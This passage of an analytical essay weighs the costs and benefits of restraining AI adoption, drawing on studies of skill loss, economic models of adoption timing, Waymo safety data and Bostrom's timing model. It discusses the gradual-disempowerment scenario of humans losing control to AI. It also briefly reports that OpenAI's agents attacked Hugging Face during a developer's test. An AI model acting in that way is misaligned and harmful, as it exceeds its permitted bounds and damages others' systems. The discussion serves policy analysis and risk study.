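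Adults learning on the job show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, which published the research. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when an AI's work goes wrong.

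Some programmers learned well with AI. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent on the quiz, while the four who let it write everything averaged 39 percent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been the ones who chose to ask about concepts. The quiz came straight after the task, and a month of real work with the library might have closed the gap.

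The largest and shortest of these experiments were the three in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which had 1,222 participants in total and sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. In the second, people solved fraction problems with or without AI, then the researchers removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI got 71 percent right, compared with 77 percent for the others. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers got 65 percent, and those who had asked for hints got 76 percent. In the third experiment, which tested reading comprehension, people whose AI was removed also did worse than those who never had it.

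A quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget how to subtract fractions. The AI users had missed some practice, and they may also have been less willing to try once the help was gone, since their pay didn't depend on right answers. The result is useful evidence of how people react to losing AI suddenly, but weak evidence of what years of use do to them.

Longer studies have other weaknesses. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Practice that looked like AI use was associated with slower improvement, except among users who had qualified for elite competitions. But people who would have improved slowly anyway may be more likely to rely on AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the huge records of how people use AI don't measure what they learned, and that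 the experiments that do measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

There is decent evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them, some evidence that experts get worse while they use it, and no good evidence that either effect is permanent. I worry more about doctors who start work in 2030 and have never done the job without AI than about today's experienced doctors.

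### Why people might rely on AI too much

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, argues on theoretical grounds that people won't choose the right amount of reliance on AI. They might if they bore all the consequences themselves. In his model, people keep up their ability to handle unfamiliar problems by working things out for themselves. AI that supplies answers saves them this effort, so they produce more today but become less able to cope when circumstances change.

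Let a be how intensively people use AI, B(a) the immediate benefit, z their ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and H(z) the future value of that ability. Private users choose a to maximise

B(a) + β_P × H(z)

while the best choice for society maximises

B(a) + β_S × H(z)

The private and social calculations differ only in the weight on the future value of the ability, and the private weight β_P is smaller than the social weight β_S. For example, a doctor who can still diagnose patients without AI can teach younger doctors and help a neighbouring hospital when its AI system fails. Her own clinic earns nothing from this, so it has too little reason to preserve her ability. Since the ability z falls as AI use a rises, private users choose more AI than is best for society.

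Battu illustrates this with an example in which a ranges from 0 to 1, the private weight is 0.035 and the social weight is 0.58. With his formulas, the total value to society is highest, at 1.20, when a is about 0.47. Private users do best when a is 1, but their ability then eventually collapses and the total value to society is about 1.04.

Battu's model also gives a reason why giving up AI might not be enough to restore a skill. He assumes that a skill is harder to rebuild when little of it is left, because learners need mentors and working routines. Below a threshold, the skill keeps declining even after people give up AI, and only deliberate retraining can restore it. But this result is much less frightening than the word "collapse" suggests. In his illustration, the threshold is about 5 percent of the maximum, so anyone who gave up AI before losing nearly all of the skill would recover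 it without deliberate retraining.

This result is theoretical. Battu chose the numbers for illustration, didn't estimate them from data, and assumes that private users undervalue the ability. The result also reverses if AI makes people explore more, for instance by prompting them for their own diagnosis before offering one, because private users would then adopt too little AI. The experiment with two mathematics tutors suggests that both kinds of tool exist.

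In *Training for Obsolescence?*, Andrew Peterson (2025) makes a related theoretical argument about schools. A school that buys AI because it raises test scores may neglect skills that nobody tests, such as persistence, and the students bear the loss years later. This seems plausible, since a head teacher is more likely to lose her job over this year's results than over skills her students lack as adults.

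### Reorganised institutions

An organisation can find it hard to stop using AI even if its staff have kept all their skills. Imagine that the clinic has ten doctors, that the AI note-taker saves each of them an hour a day, and that each uses the hour to see three more patients. The clinic now treats 30 more people a day. Three years later, it has signed a lease and set its budget based on those extra patients, and the typists have found other jobs. If the clinic gives up the note-taker, the doctors may still write good notes, but they will lose the hour they spend on the extra patients. The clinic must then turn away 30 patients a day or hire people to replace the typists.

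Records and suppliers also make it harder to go back. If the billing software is set up for notes in the format the AI produces, the clinic has to change that software too. The clinic might also buy its note-taker from one company and its booking agent from another without realizing that both run on the same developer's model, so it could lose both on the same day.

The number of organisations that withdraw together matters even more. One clinic can hire agency typists next week, but ten thousand clinics can't, because there aren't enough typists. If people discovered that advanced AI was dangerous in general, everyone would have to withdraw at about the same time. One organisation's successful return to its old methods is therefore weak evidence about the situation in premise 4.

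Most organisations aren't in this position yet, since they haven't fully built AI into their core operations. Tracking how many have would be useful, probably more so than knowing how many firms use AI at all.

### Cases where people went back

Some organisations have already moved work from AI back to people. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant, so the reversal was only partial.

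The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself faster. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff's union objected that calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and said the workers could stay. This was easy to undo because the bank had announced the cuts only weeks earlier and many of the workers were still there.

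Public bodies have also withdrawn tools. In August 2020 Britain's Home Office stopped using an algorithm that sorted visa applicants by risk, after campaigners challenged it in court as discriminatory. The same year, the Los Angeles Police Department gave up PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen. Both tools were much simpler than today's AI, and they only advised staff. Visa officers still decided applications and police officers still patrolled, so neither organisation had to rebuild a lost workforce.

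These cases support a fairly optimistic view of early reversals by a single organisation after visible failures. They are weaker evidence that people could give up a tool that has worked well for ten years. Klarna's customers complained, and calls kept coming in to the bank. Managers get no such signal if an AI does its daily work perfectly and the danger is what a more powerful successor might do.

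Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended for about 18 days in 2026. Its users could still turn to ChatGPT and other rivals, much as people who joined the QuitGPT boycott could turn to Claude. This is reassuring if a single product turns out to be faulty, but it is little evidence that hospitals, banks and software companies could do without all advanced AI for a year.

### Lost power to decide

Each of these reversals required somebody with the power to order or force it. The bank's staff had a union, and the visa applicants had campaigners and a court. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could slowly remove this kind of power, even if no AI rebels and nobody intends it.

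The argument starts from the premise that large institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Cultures need people to create stories and ideas and pass them on. People who are needed can bargain, because they can strike, quit or refuse to obey.

Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better than people at nearly all of this work. Firms that keep their human staff lose business to those that replace them, and countries fear losing a war if they keep human generals while others don't. Each replacement can look sensible to whoever makes it, but together they leave institutions with less need of people, and so less reason to serve them. Wages become a smaller part of the economy, and firms focus more on buyers other than workers. The state collects its taxes from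 a few AI companies instead of from millions of workers, and a general strike no longer threatens it. AI systems write and select most of what people read, so ideas can spread without benefiting readers.

Kulveit and his co-authors think these losses would reinforce one another. Rich firms could lobby governments to weaken the laws that protect people, and a culture shaped by AI could persuade people that this was fine. By the time most people wanted to reverse the process, they might no longer have enough influence to do so. That would be a permanent loss of human control, and so a catastrophe in the sense of premise 2, though it might happen without an obvious turning point.

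The argument relies heavily on the idea that people are treated well because others need them. But being needed isn't enough to secure good treatment, since slave owners needed their slaves and still treated them terribly. It isn't always necessary either, since rich countries support pensioners who will never work again. A defender can answer that slaves had little power to withhold their work, and that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. These answers are reasonable, but they also show that laws, family ties and moral beliefs provide much of the protection, and AI wouldn't automatically remove those.

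States funded largely by oil are a rough test, since they depend less on taxing their citizens. Saudi Arabia's citizens have little say in how they are governed, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government gets much of its money from something other than its people's work. Norway still needs Norwegians to run its schools, police and army, though, so it hasn't faced anything like the full replacement that Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

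Another objection is that people could own the AI. If citizens held shares in AI companies, and each had an AI adviser that served them faithfully, they might notice bad changes sooner and organise better than they do now. I find this the most hopeful reply, but it requires a government that protects small shareholders even when it doesn't need them. People would also have to spread ownership widely before they lose their bargaining power, and few governments have begun to do this.

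Today's use of AI is also very far from a loss of human control. Executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week haven't lost control of their companies. The argument gives people very little reason to avoid chatbots, and much more reason to worry about which jobs governments hand over to AI, especially jobs in which a person can refuse an order. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A country that keeps human soldiers preserves the possibility of that kind of refusal, whether or not its clinics use AI to take notes.

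## Do we learn more about harms by waiting or by using AI?

The harder it is to stop relying on AI, the more reason people have to learn about its harms before they start. They could wait while researchers test it, or they could use it and see what goes wrong. Since 2023 several economists have built models of how fast to adopt AI when nobody knows whether it is harmful. The best policy is decades of slow adoption in some models and full use at once in others, mostly because the economists make different assumptions about where knowledge of the harms comes from.

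### Option value

Option value is what it is worth to keep a choice open until people know more. Suppose a supplier offers a clinic a ten-year contract for an AI system. There is a 60 percent chance that the system works well, which would be worth 10 a year to the clinic, and a 40 percent chance that it works badly, which would cost the clinic 10 a year. If the clinic signs now and can't leave, the contract has an expected value of

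0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

If the clinic instead waits a year while other clinics try the system, it can sign for the remaining nine years only if the system works. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 90 = 54. The option value of waiting is the difference between this and the value of signing now, which is 34, even though the clinic may lose a year of benefits.

Waiting would be the worse choice if the clinic could cancel after a year, because signing now would then be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56. Waiting would also be worse if no other clinic was trying the system, as would happen if every clinic waited for its neighbours to go first. The clinic would know no more after a year than before, and the nine remaining years would have an expected value of only 18. So waiting is worth most when a decision is hard to reverse and the decision-maker can get information without acting first.

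### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023, published in an economics journal in 2024) makes the best-known case for slow adoption. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case every sector using it suffers damage and some of them can't switch back. The paper's example is secondary schools, which may be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

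Knowledge in this model comes with time alone. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if it were, then μ changes each year by about

−λ × μ × (1 − μ)

In their example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it. The damage in different sectors ranges from one to five times their output, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and people discount the future at 4 percent a year. Their formula gives the best share of sectors to have adopted at each point, for two rates at which the new technology might improve:

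| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Best share of sectors, 2.6% improvement a year | Best share of sectors, 3.8% improvement a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption starts very slowly, in the least dangerous sectors, and speeds up as people grow confident. It reaches every sector in a little over 40 years at the lower rate of improvement and in almost 60 years at the higher one.

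In this model, people should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly because its damage grows with its power, so a sector stuck with it loses more every year. A loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year and about 500, seven times as much, if it grows by 3.8 percent. By contrast, a short delay gives up only a small part of the technology's total benefits, because most of them lie far in the future. At year 20, adoption of the faster-improving technology is slightly higher because its lead over the old one has grown more, but later the risk of being stuck with it matters more.

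The figure of nearly 60 years shouldn't carry much weight. The present value of 500 is so high because 3.8 percent is almost equal to the discount rate of 4 percent, and as the two get closer, the best level of adoption falls to zero. The starting probability is also rough, because Acemoglu and Lensman took a 10 percent estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubled it to include lesser disasters. The claim that faster improvement calls for slower adoption is more credible than the number of years, but it assumes that after a disaster the technology does more harm than good in every sector. They show that without this assumption faster improvement can justify faster adoption, and that faster adoption can also be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Their model includes only lost output as a harm of delay, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of timing also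 includes the deaths of people who are waiting.

Without regulation, firms in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation, and so be among the first to use it when it should be among the last.

### Learning by doing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that AI's risks are real but that the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). Gans (2024) develops an economic model of this idea in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, published in Economic Policy in 2025. He reverses Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, so that people in his model learn whether AI is harmful only by using it.

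Suppose there are two periods, and people value the second at 0.9 times the first. Full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. Let m be the probability that AI is harmful, and x the level of use in the first period, from 0 to 1. If AI is harmful, the chance that people find out by the end of the first period is also x, so full use reveals the harm for certain and no use reveals nothing.

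If people could learn nothing, the expected value of full use in each period would be 1 − 4m, so they should adopt AI only if m is below 0.25.

Now suppose they learn and can stop. With full use in the first period, they find out whether AI is harmful and continue only if it isn't. The total value is

(1 − 4m) + 0.9(1 − m) = 1.9 − 4.9m

which is positive if m is below about 0.39. At m = 0.30, people expect to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. They should use AI fully even though they expect it to do more harm than good at first, because what they learn is worth more than the expected loss.

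If use is irreversible, whatever share of society starts using AI has to continue even if it proves harmful. As long as people would expand to full use after a first period without bad news, the total value is

(x + 0.9)(1 − 4m) + 2.7m × x(1 − x)

The last part is the value of learning. It is zero when x is 0, because nobody learns anything, and when x is 1, because people learn everything but have no decision left to make. The best level of first-period use is (1 − 1.3m) / 5.4m, with a maximum of 1. People should adopt fully only if m is below about 0.15, and not at all if it is above about 0.29.

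| Probability that AI is harmful | Best first use without learning | With learning, if use is reversible | With learning, if use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 27% | None | Full | 45% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

So when people can't reverse their use of AI, the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious and moderate pessimists less so. Someone who puts the probability at 20 percent should hold back about a third of possible use in case bad news arrives. Someone who puts it at 27 percent would otherwise refuse AI altogether, but should accept 45 percent of possible use to learn more.

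These results follow from the total value that Gans's planner maximises. Some formulas in his January 2024 manuscript don't match that total. One has a minus sign where there should be a plus, which would make the reversible threshold 0.61 instead of 0.39. The published version may have corrected these errors.

### How good does research have to be?

Gans also considers what he calls lab learning, in which researchers may detect the harm before the second period without anyone using AI. His model can be used to compare this with learning by using AI. For example, if the probability of harm is 27 percent and use is reversible, waiting for the researchers is better only if they would detect a real harm more than 89 percent of the time. If use is irreversible, that threshold falls to about 20 percent. Most organisations can probably still stop using AI, which favours using it to learn about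 its ordinary harms, but that reason will weaken as they come to depend on it.

Research is better at finding some harms than others. Companies must test drugs before selling them, and these tests are useful because a drug affects trial patients much as it affects later ones. Gans points out that laboratory tests are less useful when the harm depends on how people respond. A trial of an AI tutor can measure what pupils learn this term, but it can't show whether schools will have to abandon homework once every pupil has one. Similarly, the sepsis tool's failures became clear only in hospitals.

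But use teaches people little unless someone measures the results. A doctor who relies on a bad sepsis tool sees some patients deteriorate, as she always has, and can't tell from her own ward that the tool is at fault. To find out, someone has to compare its alerts with what happened to thousands of patients. Gans's model assumes a regulator receives evidence of harm and acts on it, which real regulators often fail to do.

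They also need alternatives to switch to. Gans worries that markets concentrate on a few kinds of AI, so the alternatives may be too far behind to use by the time a harm appears. He compares this to nuclear power, where military priorities steered the choice of reactor away from designs that might have been safer. He wants governments to fund kinds of AI that companies neglect. He also notes that countries can learn from one another's use of AI, which gives each a reason to let the others take the risk.

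### Trials before release

Guerreiro and colleagues look for a middle way between using AI fully and not using it. In their model, a regulator first decides whether a developer can release a system to everyone or must try it on a limited group. After a trial, the regulator decides whether to allow wider release or withdraw the system.

The best size for the trial depends on how quickly information accumulates. Let n be the number of people in the trial and k the number whose use would be certain to produce useful information. The chance of getting that information is

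(n / k)^α

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose that k is one million and α is 0.5. A trial with 250,000 people then has a 50 percent chance of success, and one with only 10,000 people has a 10 percent chance. In Gans's model, by contrast, the chance rises in direct proportion to use, so 10,000 people would give a 1 percent chance. This is why Gans's reversible case recommends full use or none, while Guerreiro and colleagues find that a risky system should always have at least a small trial, as long as setting up a trial costs nothing.

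Each assumption holds for some harms. A few hundred consultations could show that a clinic's AI note-taker invents symptoms. But a trial with ten AI agents wouldn't have shown what 1,200 of them would do on a shared message board.

Guerreiro and colleagues prefer direct limits to taxes because developers tend to be more optimistic than society about the dangers. A tax on future damage won't deter a developer that is sure its product is harmless, because the developer doesn't expect to pay it. The regulator could set the tax according to how optimistic the developer is, but the developer would then gain by pretending to be worried. A limit on the number of users works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. Developers may also hold trials voluntarily, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

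This all assumes that the developer can withdraw the system after the trial. If a release can't be reversed, they conclude that the regulator should simply allow or forbid it. That conclusion is too stark, because they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so a trial has no chance to prove worthwhile. In Gans's model, a partial release can still make sense, because the people who haven't yet adopted the system can stay away from it if it turns out badly.

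### A speed limit

Acemoglu and Lensman allow only for learning by waiting, and Gans's main model only for learning by doing. People do both at once, and the two can depend on each other. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used a system and several years have passed. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both kinds in a model of a firm that decides how fast to scale up a technology and can't reverse its steps. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares too little about harm to others or stands to gain more than its share if things go well.

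They recommend an "adaptive speed limit." The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it controlled the rollout, given what it knows now and could learn later. That pace becomes the maximum for the firm, which can go slower. A regulator might, for instance, allow an AI agent in 100 hospitals this year and 300 next year, but keep the limit at 100 if serious errors appear.

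Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no system of taxes, subsidies or limits gives society a better guaranteed result than this limit, whatever the firm learns and however reckless it is within the model's assumptions. The limit stops a firm that wants to go faster than the regulator would. If a firm chooses to go slower, it must have seen bad news or want to keep its options open, and since society is more cautious than the firm, society would also want it to slow down. So the result is never worse, on average, than if the regulator had controlled the technology directly using only its own information. They also prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is the only policy that offers an equally good guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

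The guarantee covers the worst case for what the firm might know and want, but not for what AI might do. To set the limit, the regulator still has to estimate how likely the technology is to be harmful and how much damage it would do. Since current forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of eighty, two regulators could choose very different limits, and the theorem would support both equally. It supports a certain type of rule, but doesn't settle whether the limit should be so high that it never slows anyone down.

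The model also has only one firm and one regulator, and the firm never breaks the limit. A country whose rivals ignored such a limit would have to consider what those rivals might build in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo say it is still unresolved where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

### Do the models apply to superintelligence?

These models treat AI as a single technology that is either harmful or not. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a technology that is harmful on a large scale is already somewhat harmful on a small one, so limited use can reveal something about the harms of much wider use. Superintelligence may be different, because an AI that can't get past a hospital's security gives people no direct evidence of what a more capable one would do after getting in.

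Using today's AI for years without serious incidents should reassure people more about superintelligence if such incidents would have been likely before a dangerous one. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of being catastrophic, and is sure that today's AI will cause no serious incidents if superintelligence is going to be safe. If a catastrophic superintelligence had a 50 percent chance of being preceded by a serious incident within ten years, ten years without one should lower their estimate to 11 percent. If that chance was only 5 percent, their estimate should fall to 19 percent. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 years without a disaster reduce its probability from 20 to 8 percent, but they assume that the dangerous technology already exists and could cause the disaster at any time. Twenty years of using AI note-takers without incident wouldn't justify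 the same confidence about a superintelligence that hadn't been built.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) explain in *Robust Technology Regulation* how false confidence can build up when harms are rare and extreme, like a pandemic or a market crash. Each step without a disaster makes a firm a little more optimistic, just enough to continue, even when society would choose to stop on the same evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a hard limit that doesn't depend on the firm's optimism and changes only when the regulator's own view does.

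In a June 2026 version of their paper, they judged that the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature, partly because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm. The following month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack shows that a quiet period can end quickly and that some dangerous behaviour can appear well before superintelligence. The behaviour appeared in a developer's own test, not in ordinary use by customers. The attack doesn't prove that a pause would have been right, and people disagree about what it was a warning of.

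Extinction is a harder problem for learning by doing. In Gans's model, learning is valuable because people who discover a harm can stop. If use is reversible and the probability of harm is 20 percent, full use is worth 0.92 in total, and 0.54 of that comes from avoiding harm in the second period. If the first harm killed everyone, the 0.54 would disappear, and a damage value of 4 would be far too low. If people survived, they would learn that using AI had been safe, but the experiment wouldn't have protected anyone.

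Gans doesn't claim otherwise. He is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and says that fears of catastrophe are mostly about a more general AI that doesn't exist yet. He also doubts that learning, whether by waiting or by using AI, can do much about AI concentrating power in a few hands, which is close to what the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts. His model is a good argument against delaying a scheduling tool for fear of ordinary mistakes, but it gives little support for experimenting with superintelligence.

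### Is it better to fail early?

Learning by doing could still help with superintelligence if weaker AI failed first, in ways that people survived. In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne extend this idea by imagining a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now.

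Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A serious AI failure, which they suggest defining as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

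They conclude that people shouldn't provide safety measures. They present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but its conclusion is highly implausible, and they challenge readers to say which premise is false. They don't argue for adopting AI faster, but an opponent of caution could use similar reasoning to claim that people should use AI widely now, while its failures are small, rather than first encounter failures when it is far more powerful.

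One response is that safety might improve faster than AI becomes dangerous, so the failure never comes. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people, and that it requires precision while destruction doesn't. Even if safety measures usually worked, one lapse late in the process could be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could control superintelligence indefinitely, but they fall well short of showing that failure is certain.

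Another response is to soften the fall. Cappelen and colleagues think that this will usually fail too, because undoing damage is harder than causing it and some of these measures would also delay the failure. But they concede that if someone fixed handles to the rock, the climber would get higher but could also grab them on the way down. A higher fall might then do less harm, in which case premise 2 would be false.

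The argument also pays too much attention to the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first attack would then be much larger. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that AI is different because its later disasters aren't certain, and a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. That requires people to learn from small disasters, and elsewhere in the paper they doubt that people can learn from failures quickly enough to keep up with AI. If they are right, people will go back to taking the same risks after a small disaster, and it won't have helped them prevent a larger one.

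The climber could also come down. Someone certain that she would fall would tell her to stop rather than worry about the chalk. For AI, the equivalent is to stop developing more powerful systems. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of research as a possible consequence of their argument.

Whether cautious adoption resembles the chalk depends on what people are cautious about. It does if a country keeps AI out of its hospitals while laboratories continue to build stronger systems, because its doctors may then have their first experience of AI failure with a much more dangerous machine. But a hospital that tries an AI agent on one ward, records every mistake and reports it to other hospitals has its failures early and keeps them small. It can learn that the agent orders the wrong blood tests without 10,000 people dying first.

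## What does delay cost?

Premise 5 is that what we lose through restraint is worth less than what it protects. Restraint can delay the use of tools that already work, or it can delay the arrival of superintelligence. A hospital that spends a year testing an AI scan reader causes only the first kind of delay, while a country that bans the training of more powerful models risks the second.

The number of people who die each day of diseases that superintelligence might cure is relevant to whether its development should be banned, but almost irrelevant to whether a clinic should try an AI note-taker with two doctors before the others use it.

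### Self-driving cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the think tank RAND, modelled how many American lives would be lost by waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios. In the first, the cars went on sale in 2020, when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver. They were about 90 percent safer by 2035 and saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators kept the cars off the market until 2040, when they were almost perfect. Buyers then switched faster, but the cars saved only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting led to 520,000 more deaths, or about 10,000 a year.

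Introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined. Kalra still didn't recommend selling the cars as soon as they were safer than the average driver. One bad crash could cause a backlash that halted the industry, so she thought the right moment was probably somewhere between that point and when the cars were nearly perfect.

Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, but Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, now runs about 4,000 driverless taxis in American cities. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the taxis had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over those miles, a difference of 841. That works out at about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. At those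 rates, a city that kept out a fleet driving 50 million miles a year would have about 155 more injury crashes annually.

Waymo produced these figures itself. It raised the human total to allow for crashes that drivers never report, but without that adjustment its injury rate would still be roughly three quarters lower than the human one. The taxis often drive empty between passengers, and some of those miles replace no human driving. But their injury rate is 18 percent of the human one, so they reduce injuries overall as long as more than 18 percent of their miles replace miles people would have driven.

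The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, independently studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the taxis had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The rate for all crashes that a driver would normally report to the police was 68 percent lower overall. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

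Some critics object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average human fleet that includes old cars. They think the results mainly show that automatic emergency braking works, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). If they are right, cities could prevent some of the same injuries by getting automatic braking into ordinary cars, and keeping Waymo out would lead to fewer additional injuries than the raw comparison suggests.

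There is much less evidence about deaths, the outcome RAND counted. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and more than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, about one death per 80 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

Waymo's taxis seem to be much more than 10 percent safer than human drivers, so their record also doesn't test whether it is wise to release cars that are only 10 percent safer. It does show that keeping the taxis out now probably leads to more injuries. Officials in some of the largest American cities still hesitate to allow them, citing traffic disruption and drivers' jobs. Superintelligence gives these officials little further reason to wait, since it is hard to see how a driverless taxi would make a catastrophe more likely or harder to escape.

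### Forgone output

For most firms, delay means lost output rather than lost lives, and the loss is easy to overestimate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). In the McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, the share of large organisations scaling AI agents rose sharply in a year, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

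The clinic with ten doctors can see 30 more patients a day with its note-taker, so waiting a year to adopt it would mean 7,500 fewer appointments over 250 working days. But if many of those patients need a specialist who is already fully booked, the extra appointments would lead to few extra treatments.

The clinic loses far fewer appointments by running a trial than by refusing the note-taker. If two of the doctors use it for three months before the other eight start, the clinic gives up about 1,500 appointments. It may also avoid spending money on a tool that doesn't work.

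Gains in final results are small today but may grow. Firms may need years to reorganise around AI, so those that start later may also finish later. Executives may also be unable to tell how much of their firms' profit comes from AI. For now, though, the evidence suggests most firms lose little by adopting AI in stages.

### If nobody builds it, everyone dies

Delaying superintelligence could do far more harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill her at once, but without it she will die before long. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

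In this paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway. In practice he considers the people alive today, who he assumes have 40 years left on average. He supposes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years.

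Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Compared with never launching it, an immediate launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The figure is high because 1,400 years is much longer than 40. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to stop, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the break-even risk would rise to 67 percent.

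Nobody knows what superintelligence could do for medicine, as sceptics may point out, but this uncertainty lowers the break-even risk less than one might expect. Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that a successful launch leads to 1,400 years of life, and otherwise people still get 40. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the break-even risk is still 77 percent.

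More importantly, this calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Many people who want to stop its development today would accept it later if it were safe.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. But about 2.5 percent of people die each year, and those who die during the wait lose their chance of a much longer life. If the risk of an immediate launch is 20 percent and a year of research removes a twentieth of it, waiting a year lowers the risk by one percentage point. In that year 2.5 percent of people die, four fifths of whom would have survived an immediate launch. That is 2 percent of everyone, so waiting is worse than launching immediately. If the risk is 50 percent, the same research lowers it by 2.5 points, and only 1.25 percent of people die who would have survived a launch, so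 waiting is better.

The best delay in years is

(1 / r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

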